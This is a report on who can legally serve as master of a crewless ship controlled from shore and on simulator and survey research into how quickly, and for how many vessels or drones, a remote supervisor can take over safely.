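The Australian statutes also give some support to the view that a master must be aboard. They define crew or "seafarers" as people who work on board, but do not include this requirement in the definition of a master. Lawmakers may have left the master's location open deliberately or thought it too obvious to state. One of the statutes lists the master among the seafarers who work on board, which suggests the second explanation.

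### Rules about the bridge

Other rules are harder to reconcile with a master ashore because they specify where people must be. STCW, IMO's convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, requires the officer in charge of the navigational watch to be physically present at all times on the bridge or in a directly associated place such as the chartroom. The rule applies to the officer on watch, not specifically to the master, but a crewless ship has nobody aboard who could meet it.

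In *Remote Controlled and Autonomous Shipping*, Soyer, Tettenborn and Leloudas consider how English law would treat a container ship sailing from Hull to Plymouth under the control of a centre in Swansea. They think it very doubtful that the centre would count as a bridge. Jokiranta argues that it could, if people there can learn and do at least as much as they could on board. That would be a sensible standard for a new rule, but it stretches the present one, because Swansea is much farther from the bridge than a chartroom is.

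Port rules can be stricter still. When Soyer and colleagues wrote, the Humber's bye-laws required at least two people on board a ship under way and a competent person on its bridge. A master in Swansea could therefore have full command of an uncrewed ship under the Merchant Shipping Act but be unable to bring it lawfully into Hull. Soyer and colleagues propose lifting such rules for autonomous ships that meet set safety standards, and requiring owners to nominate someone to act as master under port law.

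They also want to change the law on salvage, the rescue of ships and cargo for a reward. A master can sign a salvage contract on the owner's behalf. Under their proposal, "master" would include whoever controls the ship from the centre at the time. The MASS Code allows the master and the operator at the console to be different people, so this wording could let both sign, perhaps with rival tug companies. Defining "master" by command rather than control would avoid that.

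Governments have disagreed about overriding authority. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records that one delegation argued in May 2024 that the ISM Code's wording implies a master on board. The group did not adopt this reading and recalled its earlier agreement that the master may not need to be on board, depending on the technology and on whether anyone else is on board.

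### The flag state's duty of control

Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships, and to ensure that each is in the charge of an appropriately qualified master and officers. Neves da Luz points out that UNCLOS does not make a master's legal authority depend on being on the bridge. On this reading, a qualified master ashore can satisfy Article 94 if the flag state actually exercises control over the ship.

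Halog and Margat (2025), in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*, are much less confident. They argue first that Article 94 does not reach a building on land, because it belongs to a part of UNCLOS that Article 86 limits to the sea. This argument seems to exclude too much. Article 94 also requires flag states to have ships surveyed before registration, and surveyors usually do that in a port or shipyard. Flag states have always done much of their work under this duty ashore, even though the duty concerns ships at sea.

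Halog and Margat's second argument is that remote operators are not crew, because a treaty about the sea must mean people who serve at sea. Article 94 gives the flag state jurisdiction over a ship's "master, officers and crew", but UNCLOS does not define "crew". The dominant view among legal writers is that remote operators belong to the crew because they do its work. Since Halog and Margat count the master as part of the crew, their argument would exclude a remote master too.

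A 1999 judgment supports the broader view. In the M/V Saiga case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated a ship as a unit that included "every person involved or interested in its operations", all linked to the flag state. That wording would easily cover a master ashore. But Halog and Margat object that the tribunal was dealing with a conventional ship. The tribunal was also deciding a narrow question, whether the flag state could claim compensation for foreign crew members. The judgment does not give that state a right to send inspectors into another country.

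National law may treat the master and the other operators differently. In Australia, the chief controller might be the master, but the other operators could not be crew because they are not on board. They might not legally be seafarers, so the rules on seafarers' certificates and hours of rest might not cover them. Ordinary employment law would still protect them.

### One ship, three states

Halog and Margat's last argument, about enforcement, is much stronger. Suppose our container ship is registered in State A, its master works at a centre in State B, and the ship is passing eight miles off the coast of State C.

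State B can inspect the centre whenever its own law allows. State A cannot send inspectors there without State B's consent. In the Lotus case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. A conventional ship can return home for inspection, and inspectors can check it in foreign ports, but a centre never leaves State B. State C can inspect the ship when it calls at a State C port, but has no right to enter the centre.

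State A still has some leverage. It can refuse to approve the centre unless State B agrees to visits. If State B later stops the visits, State A can withdraw the ship's safety certificate and ask port states to detain the ship. But these measures are slow and need other countries' help. If intruders break into the centre during the voyage, only State B's police can remove them. State B would have good reason to act against a break-in on its soil, but Article 94 does not oblige it to protect a ship that flies another country's flag.

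Arresting the master is also easiest for State B. As McDougall notes in The Maritime Executive, the country where a remote master sits can apply its own criminal law to what the master does there. State A could bring charges under its own law, but it would need to extradite a master who stayed in State B. State C's police might have grounds to board the ship, but they would find nobody to arrest. They could perhaps detain the ship instead.

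After a collision on the high seas, Article 97 of UNCLOS allows only the flag state or the accused person's own country to prosecute the master or anyone else in the service of the ship. If the person ashore counts as the master, State B could not prosecute a foreigner for causing a collision from a desk in its own capital. A person ashore who counts neither as the master nor as serving the ship would lack the protection that every master at sea has.

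All three states can give orders that affect the voyage. State A sets the safety rules for the ship. State C can regulate traffic in its territorial sea, up to 12 miles from the coast, so the master must keep to its traffic lanes. If the ship enters port, State C may also require a pilot, who could in principle work remotely too. Soyer and colleagues want the remote operator to remain able to take back control from a remote pilot who is clearly drunk or incompetent.

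State B has no authority over the ship's course, but it has a great deal over the building where the master works. If its fire service clears the building or a court closes the centre over an unpaid debt, the master has to leave the console while the ship is off another continent. SOLAS regulation V/34-1 cannot be expected to keep firefighters or bailiffs out. Officials in State B could not force a master on board to leave the bridge unless the ship came within their reach.

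### Agreements between the flag state and the host

The most practical solution is for States A and B to agree in advance on inspections, investigations and emergencies. In 2024, IMO's Legal Committee supported using the ISM Code as a model. Under that code, another government or an approved organisation can audit a shipping company's office abroad and issue its certificate. Halog and Margat see an important difference in that the people steering a conventional ship remain under the flag state's jurisdiction even when the company's office is abroad. An audit of a remote operations centre, by contrast, covers the place where people steer the ship.

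An agreement would also depend on State B continuing to honour it, since State B could shut out State A's inspectors even if doing so broke international law. State A could instead delegate all supervision to State B. Halog and Margat object that State A would then have little real connection with its own ship, although Article 91 of UNCLOS requires a "genuine link".

Governments are divided too. In 2025 the CMI reported on a survey of 12 states with a significant share of the world's shipping tonnage. Some saw no legal or practical obstacle to a centre abroad, while others raised problems with definitions, conflicting laws and enforcement. One warned that such arrangements would reduce the flag state's duties to "notional rather than actual control".

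Halog and Margat conclude that present law bars a flag state from registering an autonomous ship whose control centre is in another country. This goes too far, because Article 94 requires effective control, not exclusive control, and flag states already rely on foreign ports and private classification societies to check their ships. Iva Parlov, a legal scholar they quote, takes the more moderate view that the flag state will not always have effective control unless the centre is on its territory or it has a special agreement with the host country. If the centre were abroad and there were no such agreement, the flag state would have trouble showing that its control was effective.

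Parlov also examined the problem for the Norwegian Maritime Authority. The Authority's *Study on jurisdiction for remote operation centres* describes an agreement on autonomous ships that Norway and six other countries signed in 2024. The agreement sets up a framework for exchanging knowledge and information, but it does not let one country's inspectors into another's centre.

### Helping people in distress

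Article 98 of UNCLOS obliges flag states to require the masters of their ships to help people in danger at sea. A master who learns that someone is in distress must go to their rescue as fast as possible, where that can reasonably be expected, but need not put the ship, crew or passengers in serious danger.

A crewless ship has nobody on board to endanger, so its master has fewer grounds for staying away from a rescue in a storm. But no one is there to lower a boat or pull a swimmer from the water. The ship might still relay messages, shelter a liferaft from the wind or release rescue equipment. If the law required only what the ship could already do, an owner could reduce the duty to rescue by buying a ship with no rescue equipment. Chapter 21 of the MASS Code addresses this by calling for each ship to have a rescue plan and equipment that works without a crew.

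Neves da Luz therefore argues that a remote master must be able to make the ship do what the law requires of a master, not just direct it. This test is demanding for a cargo ship but fair, because people in the water do not choose which ship is nearest.

### Whether the flag state answers for the master

If the master ignores a distress call off State C and people drown, State C might want to hold State A responsible under international law. One way is to show that the master's conduct counts as State A's own, which lawyers call attribution. The usual tests for attribution come from the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001.

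As a rule, a private person's conduct does not count as the state's. The main exceptions relevant to a master are:

- The master is an organ of the state, as on a ship that the government itself operates.
- National law gives the master some governmental authority, and the conduct was an exercise of it.
- The state instructed, directed or controlled the conduct.

The master of our container ship works for a private company, and rescuing people is a humanitarian duty and not normally an exercise of governmental power. The control required by Article 94 probably does not make the master an agent of State A, because certifying a master and inspecting a centre are very different from directing a particular decision. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice required effective control of the specific operation in which the wrong occurred. A private master's conduct will therefore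 rarely count as the flag state's.

None of these tests depends on where the master is, so moving the master ashore changes little. But State A can also be responsible for its own failure to supervise. In a 2015 opinion on fishing, the tribunal that decided the Saiga case held that flag states must have enforcement mechanisms to monitor compliance with their rules. The same reasoning would probably apply to rescue. If State A let a master work from a centre it could not inspect, State C could complain about that decision without attributing the master's conduct to State A.

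### Why the authority cannot pass to software

The joint working group agreed in 2024 that a master may delegate certain tasks but not the overriding authority. Legal writers generally hold that software cannot have this authority, partly because British and American law define the master as a "person" or an "individual" and Article 94 requires the master to have qualifications.

Some arguments rest on what software can do. The collision regulations require a ship to depart from their ordinary rules when that is necessary to avoid immediate danger. Jokiranta argued in 2019 that a programmed system could not improvise in this way, so a person had to be able to take over. That argument is weaker now because newer AI models can respond to scenes that nobody programmed them to handle, although, like people, they can still be unreliable.

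Another argument is that states may escape responsibility if no human is in command, because the 2001 articles on state responsibility offer no clear basis for attributing software's conduct to a state. This is a reason for caution, but a weaker one than it seems, because people still decide whether to launch the ship and what the software may do.

A better reason to require a human master is that a master must be able to refuse an employer, and the employer or its supplier can reconfigure software. A shipping company that wanted a bolder software master could order an update. It can pressure a human master, but it cannot change that person's judgement so quickly.

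A ship with no human supervisor might therefore have no master in law. In Australia, it might not even count as a "vessel", because the statutory definitions depend on navigation, which English case law describes as planned or ordered movement from one place to another. The Australian association thought that this implied some human decision-making, and that a fully autonomous ship would qualify only if its AI exercised similar judgement. Even if the ship qualified, the AI would not be its master.

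### What a mandatory code could change

The mandatory version of the MASS Code, due to take effect in 2032, could resolve much of the uncertainty about the master. Article 94 requires flag states to follow generally accepted international regulations. Neves da Luz doubts that a voluntary code qualifies, but a binding and widely accepted one would be much more likely to. The mandatory code could establish that a qualified master ashore is enough. IMO would also need to amend STCW, a separate treaty whose rule about the bridge would remain in force despite a new chapter of SOLAS.

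A mandatory code could also oblige host countries to admit the flag state's inspectors, since the Lotus judgment lets a state act on foreign territory when a treaty permits it. This obligation would bind only countries that accepted the code, and they would probably be more willing to admit inspectors than police.

Each country would still have to revise its own laws on ports, salvage and crews, and could do so before 2032. Jokiranta recommends rewording chapter 6 of the Finnish Maritime Code, and Britain's Department for Transport has consulted on how to define an autonomous ship's master and remote operator.

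Halog and Margat would go further by changing the law of the sea so that several states could share jurisdiction over a ship and its remote control centre. Both this change and a clear rule on who may prosecute a remote master after a collision on the high seas would require amending UNCLOS or adding a separate agreement. States have never formally amended UNCLOS, although they have added agreements on matters such as fishing and seabed mining. A flag state that wants certainty sooner can require the centre to be in its territory.

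## Whether a remote supervisor can take over in time

A master ashore may have every legal power over the container ship and still lose it if nobody at the centre understands what is happening until the ship is too close to turn away. In paragraph II/8.7.2 of the MASS Code, IMO reasons that running such a ship without any human interaction "has limitations". It therefore wants the responsible crew and remote operators to "always be able and prepared" to take over from the software, "without risk to the outcome of the task".

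That is a demanding standard, and researchers have only begun to test whether people can meet it. Most of the evidence comes from simulators or from masters' memories of ordinary ships, and the samples are small.

### What has to fit into the time budget

Five things have to happen before a remote supervisor can save the ship. The software or the supervisor must detect the danger. The alarm and the pictures must cross the satellite link, and the supervisor's command must cross back. The supervisor must understand the situation and then decide what to do. Finally, the ship must complete the manoeuvre. If the time budget runs from the moment the ship's sensors could first pick up the danger until the moment of collision, the design works only when:

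detection + link delay + understanding + decision + manoeuvre ≤ time budget

The earlier example of the drifting barge subtracted the time for the turn from the time budget before counting, which gives the same result. Takeover time is the time needed to understand the situation and decide what to do.

Engineers can use sea trials to measure how long the manoeuvre takes. The link delay is usually short, but if the link fails, the delay has no upper limit and only the software can act. In III/17.2.3, IMO calls for the connection to account for network latency but sets no maximum. The time the supervisor needs to understand the situation is the hardest term to predict, because it depends on the person, what they were doing a minute earlier, and what the screens show.

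### How long masters take on ordinary ships

On a conventional ship, the master is often asleep or doing paperwork while a junior officer keeps the watch. When the officer calls, the master has to find out what is wrong and take charge, often without knowing how urgent the call is. A remote supervisor called by an autonomous ship is in a similar position, and *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to estimate takeover times for autonomous ships.

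Forty-seven qualified masters answered an online survey. Of these, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, about 11 times each on average. The masters estimated that reaching the bridge and understanding the situation well enough to make decisions took them 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimate for an emergency was 10 minutes. Experience made almost no difference to the estimates.

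The masters also recalled their most recent and most stressful calls. On average, they took 3.2 of the 10.3 minutes available in the most recent call and 3.1 of the 8.1 available in the most stressful one. They had less time in the stressful cases but were hardly any faster. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that the master hurries every time because the officer has no time to explain the urgency over the phone, and the master only learns of it on arrival.

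The five spare minutes are a difference between two averages. A master who needs 10 minutes would still be too late for an emergency with the average 8.1 minutes available. Wróbel and colleagues do not report how often that happened, though they suspect that officers sometimes called too late. Masters most often named collision avoidance as their most stressful kind of call, although they must have dealt with close encounters many times.

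The figures also depend on memory. Only 37 masters answered every question, and all were volunteers reached through shipping companies and seafarers' associations. Such a group probably includes fewer masters whose slow response ended in a wreck than masters who arrived in time.

### The sum for a ship at 18 knots

At 18 knots, the container ship covers 0.3 nautical miles a minute. It travels about 0.9 nautical miles in the 2.9 minutes that masters need on average in an emergency, and 1.5 nautical miles in the five minutes that nine of the 47 masters said they needed.

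Some takeovers are much quicker. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) on highly automated inland vessels, which found that takeovers could be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Because 20 seconds is a minimum rather than a typical figure, it is an optimistic starting point for the calculation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a ship meets a drifting barge. The software needs 30 seconds to recognise that it cannot deal with the barge, the link adds two seconds, the supervisor takes 30 seconds to decide once the situation is clear, and the ship needs 200 seconds to turn clear. That adds up to 262 seconds, not counting the time the supervisor needs to understand the situation. The table shows how far away the barge must be when the sensors first detect it, assuming the ship holds its speed.

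| Time to understand | Distance covered meanwhile | Total time needed | Least distance at first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.1 nautical miles | 4 min 42 s | 1.4 nautical miles |
| 2.9 minutes | 0.9 nautical miles | 7 min 16 s | 2.2 nautical miles |
| 5 minutes | 1.5 nautical miles | 9 min 22 s | 2.8 nautical miles |
| 10 minutes | 3.0 nautical miles | 14 min 22 s | 4.3 nautical miles |

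If the sensors detect the barge at three miles, a supervisor who needs five minutes has 38 seconds to spare, and one who needs ten minutes is too late to avoid a collision. If the barge were instead a ship approaching at 12 knots, the two ships would meet in six minutes. The supervisor would then have 98 seconds to understand the situation, less than the 2.9 minutes the average master needs.

The company can increase the time available with better sensors, slow the ship so that it covers less water while the supervisor decides what to do, and shorten detection with software that registers its own limits sooner. IMO supports faster detection in II/13.4.1, which suggests an alert when a critical system is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, as well as when it has already left them.

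If the average takeover only just fits the time budget, a large share of takeovers will be too slow. A company should therefore base its calculation on a takeover time from the slow end of the range, measured with its own supervisors and screens.

### What changes when the supervisor is ashore

The survey figures include the walk to the bridge, and the masters did not say how much of the time they spent walking. A supervisor already at a console does not have to make that walk, but may first have to break off from another ship. A master elsewhere in the building still has to come to the console.

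A remote supervisor saves the walk but loses what seafarers call ship sense, the feel of the ship through its motion, vibration and sound. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024), a study of engine monitoring from shore, cites research in which sight supplied most of what people perceived on board, followed by balance, the sense of temperature, hearing and smell. Cameras and microphones can send some of this ashore, but the supervisor still won't feel the hull shudder as it touches a sandbank.

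Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that without these cues, remote operators depend more on the ship's technology. This can be a problem in an emergency. If a faulty radar sends false data to the navigation software, the supervisor ashore may be relying on the same data, whereas an officer on the bridge can look out of the window.

In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues studied how operators use the view they have. Three people watched a simulated 16.5-metre ship steer itself between waypoints. Partway through, the remote system failed and the screen showing the view ahead went dark. The researchers froze the simulation and asked the operators what they had been paying attention to and what they planned to do. The operators then steered by hand, returned the ship to its route once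 the view was back, and faced a second failure.

In the first part of the run, the three participants spent 30%, 92% and 72% of their time looking at the view ahead. The one who spent 92% had the most simulator practice. After the view failed, all three looked at the chart more than before, as if they had learned not to rely on the view. When asked how they would keep the ship safe if the view never came back, they said they would centre the rudder and stop.

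An established way to measure situational awareness is to freeze a simulation, normally at random moments, and score people's answers to questions as right or wrong. Kawashima and colleagues stopped at fixed points and asked open questions, so their results show what three people relied on, but not how accurately they understood the situation or how long a takeover took.

A remote supervisor also loses the colleague on the bridge. In the most stressful calls that Wróbel and colleagues asked about, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective and 11 rated them as ineffective. An officer can explain that the fishing boat has been behaving oddly for ten minutes, or that the radar is malfunctioning, which is information an alarm usually doesn't provide.

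A centre could keep some of this by having a supervisor watch the ship and brief the master, much as on board. But the supervisor has to understand the situation before explaining it, so the master starts taking over after part of the available time has passed. The supervisor can save some time by using the override to start the turn and briefing the master while the ship is turning.

### Handovers and takeovers in the simulator

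Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, ran one of the more careful experiments on remote intervention. Each of 32 participants first completed a handover and then a takeover. The researchers varied five conditions:

- whether the participant was a gamer or a navigator
- whether the participant had been watching passively for 5 or 30 minutes
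- whether there were one or three vessels to watch
- whether the critical time window was 20 or 60 seconds
- whether a decision support system was available

People performed worse with three vessels, with the shorter window and without decision support. The longer watch affected how bored they were, but boredom only slightly harmed their performance. Navigators did no better overall than gamers.

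Veitch and colleagues found that people do better with 60 seconds than with 20, which is the least surprising of their results and perhaps the most useful. Even 60 seconds is a small fraction of the eight minutes that masters recalled from their most stressful calls, so the study covered emergencies in which most of that time had already passed or had never been available. The result doesn't show that 60 seconds is enough for a container ship, which may need longer than that just to turn.

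The results on skill and boredom also have limits. An intervention lasting a minute may depend more on quick reactions and familiarity with screens, which gamers have, than on the judgement a master needs to plan a passage through the Singapore Strait. Participants watched for only half an hour, so the experiment can't rule out that boredom harms performance more by the sixth hour of a shift.

Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, or one participant per combination if the researchers used them all. Such a design is good for estimating the average effect of each condition, but much weaker for estimating what happens when several bad conditions coincide, such as three vessels, 20 seconds and no decision support, which is the case a regulator would most like to know about.

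Takeovers should be harder than handovers, because nobody tells the supervisor that anything is wrong. Arholm (2019) tested something close to this in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a master's thesis written with the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN. Thirteen people with maritime training or experience watched one, three or six ships in four half-hour sessions. In three of the sessions, another vessel broke the collision rules, a vessel suddenly appeared on the chart, or a rudder failed. The control station had no audible alarms or pop-up warnings, because Arholm did not want people to rely on them.

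On average, people took 37 seconds to react when watching one ship, 25 seconds with three and 52 seconds with six. These differences were not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance, since each group had about four people and individuals varied widely. The average reaction time was 16 seconds in one incident and 65 in another. The visibility of the problem seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of ships.

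People who watched six ships felt significantly less aware of the situation than those who watched one. How aware they felt did not predict how far their ship stayed from the other vessel, but reaction time did in the one incident where a quick response could make a difference. In that incident, the closest approach averaged about 200 metres for people watching one ship and about 40 metres for those watching six, though the groups were again too small for the difference to be reliable.

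A technical fault made the task harder than Arholm had planned. The screen for the ship's condition could only change colour to show that something was wrong, so participants had to find the problem themselves. A finished control centre should give more specific warnings, so operators there may react faster than the participants did. However, people who know they are in an experiment expect something to go wrong, which may have made the participants react faster than they would in normal work.

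Arholm also describes a study by Pazouki and colleagues (2018) with 12 participants. All but one of those without special training failed to recognise an automation fault that triggered no alarm. For those who missed it, the detection time in the sum was unlimited, so a fast response afterwards would not have helped.

A safe design therefore can't rely on the supervisor to notice what the software misses. It needs a second system, ideally with its own sensors, to monitor the software and prompt the supervisor to take control while there is still time to act.

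### Stepping in at the right moment

Most of these experiments assume the supervisor should intervene. In practice, the software is usually right, and a supervisor who takes over needlessly can make a safe encounter dangerous.

A 2024 Norwegian simulator experiment tested whether a supervisor could take over in time. Seven deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship through the same eight traffic situations, which came from real ferry crossings in a fjord three to four miles wide. When the software detected a possible conflict, it called the officer to the bridge and showed its planned manoeuvre on a chart. The officer then had one to two minutes before the ship began the manoeuvre. Independent experts had judged beforehand that some of the plans were sound and others were poor or dangerous. The officers were to intervene only if necessary.

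The officers did well in simple traffic but worse in complex traffic. In one situation, all seven intervened, and the experts agreed that they should. In another, five of the seven intervened when the experts saw no need, and two of those five brought their ship too close to another vessel as a result. When interviewed afterwards, the officers had not noticed this and thought they had understood the situation well.

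One officer intervened in seven of the eight situations and another in only two. How well the officers thought they understood the software's reasoning had no clear connection with how often they were right. Several who intervened needlessly had agreed with the plan and only wanted to carry it out sooner, which an "approve and go" button would have let them do.

Seven officers are too few to show how supervisors in general would behave. They were also new to the system, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult situations, so an ordinary voyage would produce fewer mistakes. Even so, the result changes how fast reaction times in other experiments should be interpreted. The quickest officer intervened after 15 seconds, but a company that rewarded such speed could not tell from the reaction time alone whether the officer had understood the traffic or only distrusted the software.

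The time to understand therefore has to last until the supervisor understands the situation correctly, and supervisors are poor judges of when they do. Arholm's participants had the same trouble, since how aware they felt was a poor predictor of how safely they steered.

### Whether better screens would help

Designers have several ideas for helping a remote supervisor understand the situation faster. The simplest is to rebuild the ship's bridge ashore, but Arholm reports that this was not effective when Man and colleagues (2015) tried it.

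Another approach is to send the supervisor everything a bridge officer would know. Porathe and colleagues (2014) interviewed six bridge officers and identified 165 pieces of information that a remote operator might need. Arholm warns that putting all of them on the screens could overwhelm the operator. The warning looks well founded, because an operator watching several ships might need all 165 for each one.

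Hiding the less important information can backfire. *Advancing maritime technology* reports a test in which 16 marine engineers used two displays to monitor a ship's engine remotely. Both displays grouped the readings by the question they helped to answer, such as whether the cylinders were getting enough cooling. One showed every reading, while the other showed only those that engineers had rated as important and put the rest behind a click.

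The engineers worked through four simulated scenarios of nine and a half minutes, each with two faults. With the tidier display, they were slower to notice a worn cooling-water pump and a blocked air filter, and missed both more often. The displays made no significant difference for the other two faults. Every fault affected at least one reading visible on both displays, so the engineers could have caught all four without clicking. The researchers think the hidden readings required extra mental effort and drew attention away from the rest of the screen.

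This is decent evidence against one way of tidying a display, at least for engines. No group in the experiment used an ordinary display, so we can't tell whether either version improves on what engineers have now. Participants also joined by video call, used small displays, and monitored only one engine.

The operators Kawashima and colleagues studied had more basic problems. Their information was spread over three screens, one awkwardly far from the controls, and they had no view astern. A joystick that gave little physical feedback made steering harder. These faults are cheap to fix, although the researchers didn't measure how much time the fixes would save.

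Decision support has the most direct evidence behind it, since Veitch and colleagues found that people performed worse without it. But the officers in the Norwegian fjord also had a kind of support, a chart showing the planned manoeuvre, and still misjudged the complex encounters. A suggestion helps most when the supervisor can quickly tell whether it is good. The Norwegian researchers propose showing which vessels the software has taken into account, so that a missing fishing boat would stand out, but they have not yet tested this.

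Alarms are the part that IMO regulates most closely. Where practicable, one situation should cause no more than one alert, and the alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do (II/13.3). This answers the masters' complaint about bridge alarms quite well. Such an alarm might read that a barge is drifting two and a half miles ahead, that the ship must turn within four minutes, and that the water to starboard is clear. The fallback software that Christensen and colleagues tested partly follows this principle by giving a brief reason for the manoeuvre it picks. It is not yet known whether such a message would work as well as an officer's briefing.

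Software can also give the supervisor more time to take over by slowing the ship or steering it away from the danger. Where the ship has room to hold off, a sound holding manoeuvre is a more dependable remedy than better screens, which shorten only one part of the takeover, because it gives every supervisor more time, including the slow ones.

Some of the conditions that matter most to a shipping company have had little testing. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends certifying remote operators on evidence from realistic trials as well as completed courses. Those trials should include failing sensors, delayed communications, several vessels at once and emergency handovers. A company could run them in its own simulator before the ship sails.

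### What "always able and prepared" can mean

No remote supervisor can meet the standard in II/8.7.2 if it is taken literally. Satellite links fail, and some people need ten minutes to take over, while some dangers leave less than one. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* finds a contradiction between the Code's idea of an autonomous ship and the human involvement it requires, which it says II/8.7.2 acknowledges but does not resolve. A function may not be autonomous if a person must always be ready to take it over.

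A more workable reading starts from the paragraph's subject, how to divide functions between people and software. On that reading, the company must not give the software a function on the assumption that a supervisor will take over if needed, unless the supervisor can actually do so. In a later rule, II/14.2.2, IMO similarly says that remote operators should not be assigned any task they cannot carry out safely and effectively from the centre.

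When radar shows a barge ten miles away in mid-ocean, even a master who needs ten minutes has time to spare. In a busy strait, a small boat may appear from behind another ship a mile away. The container ship needs that full mile just to turn, which leaves the supervisor no time to think, and better training or screens would not change that. The company would have to slow the ship down, put a crew on board for that stretch, or show that the software can handle such encounters without help.

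A flag state could ask the company for a time budget for each part of the voyage and for takeover times measured on the actual consoles. The measurements should include faults that trigger no alarm and cases where the supervisor is busy with another ship when the trouble starts. They should also record both how quickly the supervisor intervened and whether the intervention was right. The trial period that IMO plans before the mandatory code would be a good time to collect these figures from real voyages, if companies keep the logs longer than the 30-day minimum.

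## How many agents one supervisor can command

A takeover time measured on one ship applies only if the supervisor is free when the alarm sounds. A supervisor who is already helping another ship has to finish or abandon that job first, which uses up some of the time available to take over before anyone has looked at the ship that raised the alarm.

Neither the MASS Code nor the FAA's proposed Part 108 specifies how many agents one person may supervise. Researchers' figures range from about six ships to more than 90 drones. Both figures can be reasonable because different agents require very different supervision.

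### Ninety drones and one pilot

The highest figure comes from Wing, a drone delivery company whose pilots each supervise many aircraft at once. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports how Oregon State University and Wing tested what happens when that number rises. Six of Wing's pilots each worked two one-hour sessions on the same day, using Wing's delivery screens and a simulator. They each had about 30 drones in the air in the first session. In the second session, the researchers aimed for 80 to 100 but averaged 76. Pilots tested in the first week had about 90 drones in that session, while those tested in the second week had about 62, and the researchers could not find out why.

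Both sessions followed the same script. One crewed aircraft flew near the drones, and later two flew near them, with quiet periods before and after each encounter. Near the end of the hour, the weather became bad enough to halt deliveries.

The pilots wore a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone and armbands. An algorithm turned the signals into a workload score from 0 to 100, where 20 to 59 is normal and 60 or more is overload. The average score was 28.5 or 29.4 with the smaller fleet, depending on the number of launch sites, and 29.2 with the larger one. The researchers found no significant difference in overall workload. The pilots correctly answered 93% of the questions about their situational awareness with the smaller fleet and 96% with the larger one.

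Adams and colleagues conclude that these results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance. The evidence is fairly good for average workload in Wing's kind of operation. The score moved by less than a point when the number of drones more than doubled, and a large jump would probably have shown up even with six pilots. But the pilots had very little to do in the experiment, so it is weaker evidence about performance in general.

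### One decision an hour

Wing's drones accept delivery orders, fly and deliver by themselves. A pilot can pause the system to stop further takeoffs, or command drones to land immediately. The researchers left the landing command out of the experiment and designed the encounters with crewed aircraft so that no pilot would need to pause the system. The script therefore required pilots to act only once an hour, by pausing the system when the weather turned, which takes no more effort with 90 drones than with 30.

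The eye-tracking data support this reading. With the larger fleet, the share of glances at Wing's delivery display, which shows the drones, fell from 23% to 19%, while the share at the display of crewed aircraft rose from 44% to 54%. The pilots were mainly watching the airspace, which was the same size in both sessions.

The pilots were slow to pause the system, the one action that mattered. In the first session, more than two minutes after the weather report changed, four of the six wrongly predicted what the system would do next, apparently because they had not yet paused it. Three were still wrong after more than five minutes. The pilots did better in the second session, when they knew what to expect. The first two tested had also not been told when a new weather report was due, so the briefing may partly explain the poor results.

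The overall awareness score doesn't show this because most of the questions were easy. Twelve of the 18 questions in each session asked whether the pilot expected the system's status or operability to change in the next few minutes, and the right answer was always "no" except during the bad weather. The other six asked which aircraft was flying most erratically, and when no encounter was under way, any crewed aircraft on the display counted as correct. A pilot who always said "no" and named an aircraft at random would have got at least 14 of the 18 right. None of the questions was about a particular drone.

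The order of the sessions is another problem, because every pilot had the larger fleet second, after an hour's practice with the same sequence of events. Workload in the first session was highest at the start, and many pilots said this was because they did not know what was coming. Practice could have lowered their workload while the extra drones raised it, so the design cannot separate the two effects.

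The researchers had also built a computer model of the job, in which workload grows with the logarithm of the number of drones:

w = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln n)

Here a is the workload of watching one drone and n is the number of drones. Going from 30 drones to 90 would raise workload by about 20%. The full model predicted average scores of 78 and 92, both well into overload, whereas the sensors gave 29. Adams and colleagues blame the limits of the modelling tool for the gap. They may be right, but that means these results can't reliably predict the workload of supervising 200 drones.

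Wing supplied the pilots, simulator, screens and building, and its staff triggered the encounters. The funding came through a space research association, but Wing stands to gain if regulators allow more drones per pilot, and one aim of the work was to inform the FAA. Wing's involvement doesn't make the sensor readings wrong, but it does make the choice of scenarios important. Adams and colleagues say openly that they picked factors they expected to have little effect, as a baseline, so the results can't refute much. They planned a second phase to vary factors more likely to matter, such as the size and geography of the area.

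### Three ships, or six

Ship experiments suggest the opposite. *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) reports two simulator exercises with gamers as the novices and navigators as the experts. Workload was higher with three ships than with one, and some of the control designs were particularly hard for the novices. Two of the four researchers work for Kongsberg Maritime, which has a commercial interest in remote operation, so the result goes against their employer's interest. Veitch and colleagues similarly found that people intervened less well when they had three vessels to watch.

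MUNIN, a European project that ran from 2012 to 2015, planned a control centre for about 100 crewless ships. The centre would have had three control rooms, each with six operators and one supervisor. Each operator would have looked after about six ships in the open ocean, and fewer in traffic.

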